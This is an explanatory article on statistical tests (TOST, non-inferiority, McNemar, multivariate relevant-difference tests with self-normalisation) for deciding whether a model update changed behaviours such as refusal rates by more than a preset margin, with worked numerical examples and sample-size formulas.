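# Equivalence and Relevant-Difference Tests for Behavioural Drift in AI Models

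## What a test of a model update has to decide

Developers often retrain AI models, fine-tune them on new data, compress them to run on cheaper hardware or move them to different serving software. Nearly every such step changes some of a model's responses. Even engineering work that leaves the model's mathematics untouched can do this. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) that rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently. A developer usually needs to know whether the responses have changed enough to matter.

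Equivalence tests and relevant-difference tests are statistical methods for deciding whether a model update has changed behaviour enough to matter. Both require the tester to set a margin before seeing the data, which is the largest change that is too small to matter. An equivalence test can show that the true change is smaller than the margin, and a relevant-difference test can show that it is larger. Equivalence testing developed in clinical trials, where a manufacturer may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. In AI models, both methods are used to assess behavioural drift, a change in how a model's responses score between two versions or two dates.

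### One update and 1,000 prompts

Suppose a team has an old and a new version of a chat model, and 1,000 harmful requests that the model should refuse. The team runs both versions on every request and gives each response a behaviour score, a number that records the behaviour under study. Here the score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. The old version refuses 900 requests and the new one refuses 888, so the net difference, the new average minus the old, is −1.2 percentage points. The team can release the new version, hold it back until there is more evidence, or investigate what went wrong.

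The 1,000 prompts are a sample of the requests that users might send, and a different 1,000 would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample of this size and the true value. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. If the prompts are independent of one another, intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

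How large the standard error is depends on whether the team compares the versions prompt by prompt. An unpaired comparison treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different prompts and adds up the sampling noise of both, which here gives a standard error of 1.4 points. A paired comparison subtracts the old score from the new one on each prompt, so a prompt that both versions refuse, or both answer, contributes a difference of zero. Say the new version answers 42 requests that the old one refused, and refuses 30 that the old one answered. The churn, meaning the share of prompts on which the two versions get different results, is then 72 in 1,000, or 7.2%, and the standard error is

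√[(churn − net difference²) / number of prompts] = √[(0.072 − 0.012²) / 1,000] ≈ 0.0085,

or 0.85 points. The 95% interval for the net difference runs from −2.9 to +0.5 points, where the unpaired calculation would have given −3.9 to +1.5. At values that Kübler and colleagues regard as typical for compressed language models (accuracy near 50%, churn near 10%), ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty about 2.2 times.

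A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim about the true value that the data may contradict. The most common is the no-change null, which states that the two model versions have exactly the same average score. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of getting data at least as far from it as the data observed. The tester rejects the null when the p-value falls below a threshold, by convention 5%. This threshold is also the false-positive rate, because the tester will wrongly reject a true null in 5% of samples. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false. It rises with the size of the change and the number of prompts, and falls as churn grows.

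Pairing the two versions' results on each prompt gives a test more power without requiring more prompts. When Kübler and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with a compressed version that scored 0.79 points lower, their paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002, while error bars that ignored the pairing obscured the drop. In the invented refusal case, the p-value is about 0.16, so the team cannot reject the null hypothesis of no change. Many teams would write "no difference" and release the update.

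### Two faults of the no-change null

With enough prompts, a trivial change becomes statistically significant. Suppose the team scores 20,000 prompts instead of 1,000 and finds a drop of half a point at the same churn. The standard error shrinks to 0.19 points and the p-value to 0.008, so the team rejects the null hypothesis of no change. But if it regards anything under 2 points as harmless, it has no reason to act on the result. Dette, Kokot and Volgushev (2020), in *Testing relevant hypotheses in functional time series via self-normalization*, credit a 1938 paper by Berkson with the point that any consistent test (one whose power approaches 1 as the sample grows) will detect an arbitrarily small change if the sample is large enough. They add that researchers often know before the experiment that the difference is not exactly zero. Rejecting the null then mainly reflects the size of the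 sample.

Evaluations of language models already reach this scale. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials. In a sample of that size, even a negligible departure from chance would be statistically significant, so the study tested for equivalence instead.

The no-change null still makes sense when an engineer claims that a faster server is lossless, because any real drop in accuracy, however small, refutes that claim. Kübler and colleagues built their test to check such claims. It can detect drops of 0.3 points, and in their case study it did not flag provably lossless optimisations. But the test does not suit a team that has knowingly retrained a model, because that team is not claiming that nothing changed.

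The second fault appears when prompts are few. Suppose the team has only 100 prompts, and the new version answers 6 that the old one refused and refuses 2 that the old one answered. The net difference is −4 points, more than three times the drop in the original case, yet the p-value is again about 0.16. The 95% interval runs from −9.5 to +1.5 points. If the true drop is 4 points and the true churn 8%, this test has only about 30% power, so roughly seven in ten such evaluations would miss the drop. The damage comes when someone then reports the miss as "no difference". Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers misreport non-significant results in this way. A high p-value can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one, and Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant”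 Results*, stress that readers cannot tell which from the p-value alone.

Comparisons of refusal behaviour can use too few prompts to detect small shifts. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) ran three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts and planned paired tests between them. That many prompts can reveal a large shift, and they found one in Opus 4.7, the latest of the three, where the gap between the refusal rates on dual-use and benign prompts shrank by 65%. But at a churn of 10%, 141 prompts give a 95% interval of about 5 points on either side of the estimate, so a non-significant result between two versions could easily hide a change of several points.

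### Four hypotheses

The remedy is to put the margin into the null hypothesis. Here *d* is the true net difference, Δ is the margin, and higher scores are better, as with refusals of harmful requests. The four tests in use are as follows.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejection supports | Who bears the burden of proof | Mistake that the false-positive rate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | d = 0 | d ≠ 0 | Whoever says the model changed | Announcing a change where there is none |
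| Relevant difference | −Δ ≤ d ≤ Δ | d < −Δ or d > Δ | Whoever says the change matters | Raising an alarm over a tolerable change |
| Equivalence | d ≤ −Δ or d ≥ Δ | −Δ < d < Δ | Whoever says the change is negligible | Passing a version that changed by the margin or more |
| Non-inferiority | d ≤ −Δ | d > −Δ | Whoever says the new version is not materially worse | Releasing a version that is worse by the margin or more |

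Relevant-difference and equivalence tests use the same margin but swap the null and alternative hypotheses. Dette and colleagues present them this way, with *d* as a non-negative distance. Non-inferiority testing is the one-sided version of equivalence testing. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives a medical example where it is suitable, a simpler surgical procedure that the investigators expect to do about as well as the standard one. It also suits a team that worries about weaker refusals of harmful requests but has no objection to stronger ones. On harmless requests, a rise in refusals makes the model less useful, so the team would need a separate test in the opposite direction.

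The burden of proof matters most when data are scarce, because the tester then usually can't reject any null hypothesis and the team falls back on its default. If a team releases every update it hasn't proved harmful, noisier evaluations make harmful updates more likely to pass, and after a weak evaluation it will release almost anything. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) give an example where the new model's true score is 0.20 lower, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A "no detected harm" rule blocks the update only if the whole plausible range for the change in score lies below −0.05, so it releases the model with a probability of about 56%. A non-inferiority rule requires the whole range to lie above −0.05, which reduces that probability to about 0.08%.

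The gap widens when a team checks many slices, which are predefined groups of test items such as languages or customer groups. In simulations with 512 items per slice, Zhang and colleagues made the model worse by 0.022 on one slice, against a tolerance of 0.020. The no-detected-harm rule released the harmful model in 92.7% of trials with a single slice and in 99.7% with 32 slices. The rate rises because the rule corrects for the number of tests, and therefore requires stronger evidence of harm in each. The non-inferiority rule released the model in 2.9% and 2.6% of trials, respectively. A violation so close to the tolerance is about the hardest to detect, so the simulation shows the no-detected-harm rule near its worst.

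A non-inferiority test can also reject good updates. When the same researchers tried their procedure on small networks that classify handwritten digits, every candidate failed certification, even after further training had raised average accuracy. They had only 35 to 37 certification items per class, too few to establish non-inferiority within a tolerance of 0.03.

### Three verdicts

A team can run the equivalence and relevant-difference tests on the same data by comparing one confidence interval with the margin. The standard equivalence test, two one-sided tests (TOST), gives the same result as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because TOST tests each side of the margin separately at 5%. The rows below show 90% intervals for the net difference in percentage points, with colons marking a margin of 2 points either way. The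 second row adds a case with 2,000 prompts and the same 4-point drop and churn as the 100-prompt case.

```
                   -8      -6      -4      -2       0      +2
20,000 prompts                              :    [o]        :   shown to be small
 2,000 prompts                  [---o---]   :               :   shown to be large
 1,000 prompts                            [-:--o-----]      :   undecided
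   100 prompts    [-----------------o-------:---------]     :   undecided
```

If the interval lies wholly inside the margin, the team has shown that the change is small and can release the update, as far as this behaviour is concerned. If it lies wholly beyond the margin, the team has shown that the change is large and should investigate. If it straddles the margin, the change could be tolerable or serious, so the team either holds the update and collects more prompts or keeps the old version. The procedure of Zhang and colleagues automatically keeps the old version when certification fails.

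These verdicts do not depend on whether the interval contains zero. The interval from 20,000 prompts excludes zero, so the drop is real, but it is also small. Tomek and colleagues give an example with heart rates and a margin of 3 beats per minute, where the test of difference and the test of equivalence can both be significant in a large sample. Nor does an interval that contains zero establish equivalence. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), a study of software tests written by language models, interprets an interval that crosses zero in an experiment without a margin to mean only that no effect was detected. For a later experiment, the study set a margin of 2 points beforehand and required the whole 95% interval to lie inside it for equivalence, or wholly beyond it for superiority or inferiority.

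Tests often end undecided, even with 1,000 items. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 school-level mathematics problems. Their accuracies were 74.28% and 73.70%, churn was 17.7%, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.24 to +1.34 points. Singh calculates that, at that churn, a test would need 2,730 problems to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 2 points, even if the true difference were zero.

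Recent proposals for checking model updates before release start from a fixed test suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning the suite whenever the model version or prompt template changes, to look for failures such as weakened refusals. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) would hold an update for review if it misses the threshold in any one risk category, though they concede that their thresholds are not statistically calibrated. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that the pass rate fell by more than 0.03, and use it to decide whether to promote the update, send it for manual review or block it. In simulated regressions, this rule still promoted 22% to 35% of the worse candidates, compared with 29% to 42% for a naive gate.

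## Equivalence tests for a single behaviour score

TOST comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that its product delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987) described how companies usually did this at the time. They tested the no-change null at 5% and declared the two products equivalent if they could not reject it and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% against a difference as large as the margin.

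With this "power approach", better data can turn a pass into a fail. In a study of about 12 people with a margin of 20 units, an observed difference of 10 units counts as equivalent if its standard error is 6, but not if its standard error is 2, because the difference is then statistically distinguishable from zero. TOST fails the first result and passes the second. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, also calculated how often the power approach would pass products that differ by the full margin. The worst case was about 6% for a study of 12 people and 12% for one of about 100, and it approaches 20% as studies grow. With TOST, this error rate never exceeds the significance level used for each of the two tests.

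The method is now routine in pharmacology. Tomek and colleagues note that two drugs count as bioequivalent when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average levels (geometric means) lies between 0.80 and 1.25. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) introduced psychologists to TOST and provided a spreadsheet and a software package for it. He had found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", nearly all based on a non-significant result. One of his examples is a failed replication of a study that reported harsher moral judgements among people exposed to organic food. In the replication, with 184 people, the two groups averaged 5.22 and 5.25 on a 7-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 scale points, TOST gave a p-value of 0.004, so the data ruled out an effect of that size.

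### Two one-sided tests

Suppose a team tests a new version of a chat model on 1,000 borderline requests, such as questions about the dose at which a common medicine becomes dangerous. The team scores the responses as before and sets a margin of 2 percentage points in both directions, since either more or fewer refusals could do harm. The new version refuses 60 requests that the old one answered and answers 50 that the old one refused, so its refusal rate is 1.0 percentage point higher.

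No statistical procedure can confirm that the true difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, short of measuring the whole population. TOST instead tries to rule out every difference at or beyond the margin. Let *d* be the true net difference, d̂ the observed one, Δ the margin and SE the standard error. There are two null hypotheses, d ≤ −Δ and d ≥ Δ, and the tester calculates one statistic for each:

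z(lower) = (d̂ + Δ) / SE

z(upper) = (Δ − d̂) / SE

Each statistic is the distance from the estimate to one edge of the margin, measured in standard errors. A one-sided test at 5% rejects its null hypothesis when the statistic exceeds 1.645, because a standard normal variable exceeds that value 5% of the time. The tester declares equivalence only if both tests reject.

The standard error here is 1.05 points. The lower statistic is 3.0/1.05 = 2.86, with a p-value of 0.002, so the team can rule out a fall of 2 points or more. The upper statistic is 1.0/1.05 = 0.95, with a p-value of 0.17, so a rise of 2 points or more remains possible. TOST requires both tests to reject, so its overall p-value is the larger of the two, 0.17, and the team has not established equivalence.

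The confidence-interval version follows from rearranging the two conditions:

d̂ − 1.645 × SE > −Δ  and  d̂ + 1.645 × SE < Δ

The left-hand sides are the two ends of an interval around the estimate. It extends 1.645 standard errors each way and leaves 5% in each tail, so it is the ordinary 90% interval. Both tests therefore reject at 5% exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. In the example, the interval runs from −0.7 to +2.7 points and crosses the margin's upper edge. A team that requires the 95% interval to lie inside the margin is running each test at 2.5%, which is stricter but also valid.

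Together, the two 5% tests carry at most a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, not 10%, because the true difference cannot lie beyond both edges at once. Suppose the true difference is exactly +2 points, the upper edge. The team wrongly declares equivalence only if the upper test rejects, which happens in 5% of samples, and requiring the lower test to reject too cannot raise that figure. Schuirmann found that the actual error rate is practically equal to 5% once the edges are five or six standard errors apart, and is lower in less precise studies.

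Passing an equivalence test shows equivalence only on the score tested. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to score Korean translations on a 100-point scale. Some documents came from a single translation system, while others combined passages from several systems. The average scores were 86.1 and 86.9, and TOST established equivalence within 3 points (p < 0.001). Yet when raters saw matched passages of each kind side by side, they identified the one from a single system in 87% of trials, so they could see a difference that the scores had missed. An equivalence test on refusal rates could likewise pass a model whose refusals had become rude or evasive.

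### The variance of paired pass/fail scores

The formula for the paired standard error follows from the per-prompt differences, which here are +1 on 60 prompts, −1 on 50 and 0 on the other 890. The mean of these numbers is the net difference. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean, and here the squares are easy, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The mean of the squares is therefore the churn. Averaging over independent prompts divides the variance by their number:

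SE² = (churn − net difference²) / number of prompts = (0.110 − 0.010²) / 1,000 ≈ 0.00011

The square root is 0.0105, or 1.05 points.

The refusal rate does not appear in the formula. Singh stresses that the number of items a paired test needs depends on how often the two versions disagree, rather than on how hard the items are. Some of that disagreement may be randomness that would also appear if the team ran the old version twice, and this randomness also widens the interval.

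For graded scores, such as toxicity ratings between 0 and 1, the tester can use the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences directly. Lakens gives the equivalent formula in terms of the two versions' separate standard deviations and the correlation *r* between their scores:

variance of one difference = SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂

The variance is smaller when the two versions' scores track each other more closely across prompts. Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but clusters of similar prompts usually make the true standard error larger than the formulas give.

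### McNemar's test on the same flips

McNemar's test uses the same two counts of flips, but its null hypothesis is that there is no net change. Under that null, a prompt that flips is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a general one, sets out the exact version of the test. The tester discards every item on which the two models get the same result, counts the remaining items that favour one model, and calculates how surprising that count would be for a fair coin. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided form to detect drops in accuracy. With many flips, a normal approximation is enough:

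z = (flips one way − flips the other way) / √(total flips)

For 60 flips against 50, this gives 10/√110 = 0.95 and a p-value of 0.34 (the exact version gives 0.39). The next table shows this case and two others, one with the same flip rates but 8,000 prompts, and one with 1,000 prompts and many more flips in one direction than the other.

| Data | Net difference | 90% interval | TOST p-value | McNemar p-value | Verdict for a 2-point margin |
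|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 60 flips against 50 | +1.0 | −0.7 to +2.7 | 0.17 | 0.34 | Undecided |
| 8,000 prompts, 480 flips against 400 | +1.0 | +0.4 to +1.6 | 0.0035 | 0.007 | Equivalent |
| 1,000 prompts, 120 flips against 50 | +7.0 | +4.9 to +9.1 | Above 0.99 | Below 0.000001 | Exceeds the margin |

With 8,000 prompts, the rise is statistically significant but smaller than the margin. The estimate is 1 point, halfway between zero and the 2-point margin. McNemar's p-value is therefore twice the equivalence test's only because McNemar's test is two-sided. The old power approach would have failed this update because the rise is significant.

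In the third case, churn has risen to 17% and the standard error to 1.28 points. The estimated rise exceeds the 2-point margin by 5 points, or 3.9 standard errors. A one-sided test of the null hypothesis that the rise is at most 2 points gives a p-value of about 0.00005, so the team has shown that the change is large enough to matter.

McNemar's test does not use the number of prompts that did not flip. If 60 prompts flip in one direction and 50 in the other, the p-value is the same whether the set contains 1,000 prompts or 100,000. In the larger set, the net difference is 0.01 points and the 90% interval extends less than 0.02 points either side, so TOST would easily establish equivalence within 2 points. Without the number of prompts, a reader therefore cannot tell from a McNemar p-value whether the change was small.

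### How many prompts an equivalence test needs

Power for an equivalence test is the probability of passing a version whose true change is within the margin. The easiest version to pass is one whose true net difference is zero. TOST passes it when the estimate falls within Δ − 1.645 × SE of zero, on either side. Writing Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, the chance of this is

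power = 2 × Φ(Δ/SE − 1.645) − 1

as long as Δ/SE is above 1.645, and zero otherwise. With 1,000 prompts and 11% churn, Δ/SE is 1.91 and the power is only 21%. About four in five such evaluations would fail to pass an update that had not changed the refusal rate at all.

Schuirmann calculated power by numerical integration instead, and his results agree with the formula. For a margin of two standard errors and 40 degrees of freedom, his power curve peaks at just under 25%. The formula gives 25% when its constant is changed from 1.645 to 1.684, as samples of that size require.

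For 80% power, 2Φ − 1 has to equal 0.80, so Φ has to equal 0.90, and the normal value with 90% of the distribution below it is 1.282. The margin must therefore be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors. When the true difference is zero, SE² is simply churn divided by the number of prompts, which gives

number of prompts = churn × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

For 11% churn and a 2-point margin, the answer is about 2,360.

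For 80% power, an equivalence test needs the constant 1.282. Using 0.842 is an easy mistake, because that is the constant for 80% power in an ordinary one-sided test. An equivalence test can fail on either side, so if each side has a 20% chance of failing, the two together have a 40% chance and the power is 60%. Lakens therefore divides the permitted failure rate between the two sides. Singh uses 0.842, so his requirement of 2,730 mathematics problems for comparing two compressed models gives about 60% power rather than the 80% he states. Reaching 80% would take about 3,780 problems, and his other counts need the same 39% increase.

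The margin enters the formula as a square, so halving it quadruples the requirement. The requirement also rises if the true difference is not zero, because the estimate then has less room before it reaches the nearer edge. The general formula is

power = Φ((Δ − d)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((Δ + d)/SE − 1.645) − 1

When *d* is well away from zero, the test against the farther edge almost always rejects, so power depends almost entirely on the test against the nearer edge. The number of prompts needed is then approximately (churn − d²) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (Δ − |d|)². This number grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin, because the denominator approaches zero. The table shows the number of prompts needed for 80% power at 11% churn.

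| True net difference | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,360 | 9,420 |
| 0.5 points | 3,070 | 27,200 |
| 1.0 point | 6,800 | No number is enough |
| 1.5 points | 27,100 | No number is enough |
| 1.9 points | 678,000 | No number is enough |
| 2.0 points | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A team that expects a real but harmless change should therefore use more prompts. With the 2,360 prompts that suffice for an update with no net effect, an update with a true difference of 1 point would pass less than half the time. The team also needs to estimate churn beforehand, which it can do from earlier updates of the same model or a small pilot. If churn is higher than expected, the interval will be wider and the test may be inconclusive, but the false-positive rate stays at 5%.

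At the other extreme, a test can be too small to pass anything. With 11% churn and a 2-point margin, the 90% interval is wider than the band between the margins if there are fewer than about 740 prompts. The result would then be inconclusive even if equal numbers of prompts flipped in each direction. The statisticians Hauck and Anderson proposed a more powerful test that avoids this by using the difference between the two one-sided p-values as its p-value. Schuirmann objected with a hypothetical study whose one-sided p-values are 0.44 and 0.40. The study is far from ruling out a large difference in either direction, but it passes Hauck and Anderson's test with a p-value of 0.04. He thought a compromise between the two methods might work best for moderately imprecise studies. For a release decision, though, a test that never passes on inadequate data is safer.

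### Non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test keeps only one of the two one-sided tests. If the 1,000 requests are clearly harmful rather than borderline, the team only has to check that the lower end of the 90% interval is above −2 points. In the first case of the worked example, the lower end is −0.7, so the new version passes, although the equivalence test was inconclusive on the same data. The version with 120 flips against 50 also passes, even though its refusal rate has clearly risen by more than 2 points.

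Non-inferiority involves a single test, which can fail in only one way, so 0.842 is the right constant for 80% power. At 11% churn and a true difference of zero, showing non-inferiority within 2 points takes about 1,700 prompts, compared with 2,360 for equivalence. If the new version refuses 1 point more often, the true difference is 3 points from the margin and about 760 prompts are enough.

A team has to choose the test's direction when it chooses the margin, even though these savings make it tempting to switch tests after seeing the results. If it plans an equivalence test, finds a rise in refusals and then decides that only falls matter, it has tailored the hypothesis to the data.

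A run of successful non-inferiority tests can also hide a decline. If each of ten successive updates lowers the refusal rate by 1 point, then with enough prompts each can pass a test with a 2-point margin against its predecessor, while the rate falls by 10 points in total. Comparing every candidate with both its predecessor and one fixed reference version prevents this.

### Few prompts and rare events

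All the formulas so far assume that the estimated net difference is normally distributed. The accuracy of this approximation depends mainly on the number of flips, which can be very small even in a test with thousands of prompts.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested whether language models reject flawed items and accept their valid twins, using 18 to 20 items per group, and ran some models twice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in the first run and 8 in the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. Of the other 7, 4 changed from rejection to acceptance and 3 changed the other way, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 1. The normal-approximation 90% interval for the change in rejection rate runs from about −30 to +19 points, so 18 items were too few to establish equivalence within 20 points, even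 when comparing a model with itself.

The opposite failure, in which TOST passes too easily, is more dangerous. On one group of 20 valid items in the same study, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash raised no false alarms in either run. There were no flips, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, the interval shrinks to a single point, and TOST passes for any margin. Bootstrapping, which estimates the standard error by repeatedly resampling the data, does not help, because every resample of 20 zeros contains only zeros.

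When no prompts flip, the test can be calculated exactly. If the true rate had risen or fallen by the margin Δ or more, at least a share Δ of all prompts would flip in that direction, so the chance of seeing no flips in *n* prompts would be at most (1 − Δ)ⁿ. For 20 prompts and a 2-point margin, this bound is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, well above the 5% that the test requires. It first drops below 5% at 149 prompts. In general, establishing equivalence with no flips requires about 3/Δ prompts, so a margin of 0.1 points requires about 3,000 prompts.

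Margins that small are sometimes necessary, because a margin that suits a common behaviour can be meaningless for a rare one. An update that raises the share of dangerous outputs from 0.1% to 1% increases it tenfold but stays within a 2-point margin. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, a benchmark of logic puzzles, tested whether models do equally well in English and Korean within a margin of 10 points. They restricted the analysis to the 12 of their 15 models with overall accuracy above 3%. One of the excluded models solved 0.8% of the directly translated puzzles in English and 1.0% in Korean. It would have passed only because it failed nearly every puzzle in both languages.

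The normal interval is also unreliable when there are only a few flips. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce 3 dangerous outputs that the old version did not give, and no flips the other way, with a margin of 0.6 points. The normal 90% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58 points. It excludes zero and lies inside the margin, which suggests a real but tolerable rise. Exact calculations support neither conclusion. Three flips in one direction have a two-sided McNemar p-value of 0.25, which is the chance that three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six flips, all in the same direction. Equivalence is not established either, because if the true rise were 0.6 points, there would still be up to a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer new dangerous outputs.

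Exact equivalence tests are harder to construct than the exact McNemar test. Among prompts that flip, the share that flip upwards is

(churn + d) / (2 × churn)

When *d* is zero, this share is one half whatever the churn, which is why McNemar's test can treat flips as tosses of a fair coin. At the edge of the margin, where *d* equals Δ, the share depends on the true churn, which is unknown. An exact unconditional test therefore calculates the p-value for every churn possible under the null and keeps the largest. The test is valid for any sample size, though usually cautious. The Newcombe interval, which the study of flawed items reports beside its McNemar tests, is a simpler approximation that combines separate intervals for the two versions' rates. It still has width when there are no flips. For 0 out of 20 in both runs, the 90% interval extends about 12 points either side of zero.

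A Bayesian analysis replaces the p-value with the probability that the true change is within the margin. The tester starts with a prior distribution for the shares of prompts that flip up, flip down or stay the same, updates it with the observed counts, and declares equivalence if the probability is high enough, say 95%. A common choice is a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats every combination of the three shares as equally likely. With no flips in 20 prompts, this prior gives a 36% probability that the change is smaller than 2 points. Reaching 95% requires 147 prompts without a flip, almost the same number as the exact test. For the 1,000 prompts with 60 flips against 50, the probability is about 83%, which is more informative than a result of "undecided".

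With so few flips, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior. A tester who is nearly certain beforehand that updates change little can reach 95% with 20 prompts, or even with none. Testers therefore have to fix and justify the prior, like the margin, before collecting data. Where a wrong release would do serious harm, it is also worth checking whether the conclusion holds under a prior that gives larger changes more weight.

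## Tests for a relevant change in the mean of several behaviours

An update that leaves the refusal rate alone may still make a model more toxic or more sycophantic (readier to flatter users and agree with their mistakes). A team can check for this by giving each response several behaviour scores and comparing the two versions' averages on all of them. Suppose the average rises by 2 points for refusal, falls by 1 point for toxicity and rises by 2 points for sycophancy. These net differences form a vector, δ = (2, −1, 2). Its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares, measures the overall change:

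‖δ‖ = √(2² + (−1)² + 2²) = 3 points

The relevant-difference test now has the null hypothesis ‖δ‖ ≤ Δ, and the equivalence test has ‖δ‖ ≥ Δ. Both tests also work on embeddings, the lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes to represent what a text means. Comparing average embeddings can reveal a change that the chosen scores all miss. But the coordinates of an embedding have no behavioural meaning, so it is hard to justify a margin Δ for the length of the difference.

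The null hypothesis of no change becomes less plausible with each added score, because it requires every score to stay exactly the same. Quanz and Dette (2025) make this point about long vectors in *Practically significant change points in high dimension*, citing Berger and Delampady's (1987) argument that a parameter is rarely, if ever, exactly zero. Dette and Wied (2016) applied tests with a margin to time series, and Dette and colleagues later developed a test for whole curves that also works for vectors of scores.

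### Why a margin makes the test harder

The no-change null contains only δ = 0. If two versions behave exactly alike, it makes no difference which of them produced which response, so the tester can repeatedly swap the labels "old" and "new" at random within each prompt and see how long the difference vector gets by chance. This does not work for a null with a margin, because the versions may differ under that null and swapping the labels would erase the difference.

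The null hypothesis ‖δ‖ ≤ Δ contains every vector up to length Δ, and the false-positive rate must be at most 5% for all of them. False positives are most likely when the true length is exactly Δ, so the tester calibrates the test there. With one score, this boundary is two points, −Δ and +Δ. With two scores, it is a circle, and the noise in the estimated length varies around the circle.

To see why, write the estimated vector as δ̂ = δ + e, where e is the sampling error. Its squared length is

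‖δ̂‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2 δ·e + ‖e‖²

where δ·e is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. In a large sample e is small, and ‖e‖² is much smaller still, so nearly all the noise comes from the middle term. With *n* independent prompts, the variance of that term is 4 δᵀΣδ / n, where the matrix Σ holds the variances and covariances of the per-prompt differences. The variance therefore depends on δ, which the null leaves open.

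Suppose a team scores refusal and toxicity on 1,000 prompts, with standard errors of 1 point for refusal and 0.16 points for toxicity, and sets a margin of 2 points for the length. The team should raise an alarm when the estimated length exceeds 2 + 1.645 × 1 = 3.6 points if refusal accounts for the whole change, or 2 + 1.645 × 0.16 = 2.3 points if toxicity does. Using the lower threshold in both cases would give a false alarm in about 40% of samples when refusal had changed by exactly 2 points. Using the higher threshold in both cases would miss most toxicity changes of up to 3.6 points.

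The term ‖e‖² is never negative, so it biases the estimate of ‖δ‖² upward, and the bias grows with the number of scores. If each of ten scores has a standard error of 1 point, ‖e‖² averages 10, so two versions with identical true averages will typically appear about 3.2 points apart. To remove this bias, the tester can take the dot product of the difference vectors for two different prompts and average it over all such pairs. The errors of independent prompts cancel on average, so this gives an unbiased estimate of ‖δ‖². Quanz and Dette use an estimator of this kind.

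### Self-normalisation

With independent prompts and a few scores, the tester can estimate δ and Σ from the data and put them into the variance formula. This is harder when responses depend on earlier ones, because the variance then includes the covariances between responses at every time lag. Statisticians call this total the long-run variance. Estimates of it depend on tuning choices, such as how many covariances to include. Self-normalisation avoids estimating the long-run variance.

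The tester recomputes the result on growing fractions of the data, such as the first 5%, the first 10% and so on, and uses the fluctuations to judge how noisy the final result is. Dette and colleagues do this for two independent samples. Let X₁ to Xₘ be the score vectors from the new version and Y₁ to Yₙ those from the old. For each fraction λ,

D(λ) = (sum of the first λm of the X vectors) / m − (sum of the first λn of the Y vectors) / n

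The divisors are the full sample sizes, so D(λ) is close to λδ, and its squared length is close to λ²‖δ‖². D(1) is the ordinary estimate from all the data. The normaliser V measures how far the squared length strays from this pattern along the way:

V = √( average over λ of [‖D(λ)‖² − λ²‖D(1)‖²]² )

At the 5% level, the relevant-difference test rejects its null hypothesis if ‖D(1)‖² > Δ² + 10.53 × V, and the equivalence test rejects its null hypothesis if ‖D(1)‖² ≤ Δ² − 10.53 × V.

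The critical value of 10.53 comes from a limit in which the unknown variance cancels. As the samples grow, the error in ‖D(λ)‖² behaves like λτB(λ) divided by the square root of the sample size. Here τ is the unknown long-run standard deviation, and B is a Brownian motion, the continuous random path that a random walk approaches as its steps become smaller and more frequent. On the same scale, the final error is τB(1), and the gaps inside V are λτ[B(λ) − λB(1)]. Both contain τ, so dividing one by the other removes it:

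(‖D(1)‖² − ‖δ‖²) / V → W = B(1) / √( average over λ of λ²[B(λ) − λB(1)]² )

The distribution of W does not depend on the scores or how they are correlated. Dette and colleagues simulated it using 19 fractions from 0.05 to 0.95 and found that 95% of W's values lie below 10.53.

That number looks large mainly because V is small, at roughly 0.23 standard errors of the squared length. The estimate has to lie about 2.4 standard errors beyond the margin, compared with 1.645 if the variance were known, so self-normalisation reduces the test's power. With independent prompts and only a few scores, it is better to estimate the variance directly.

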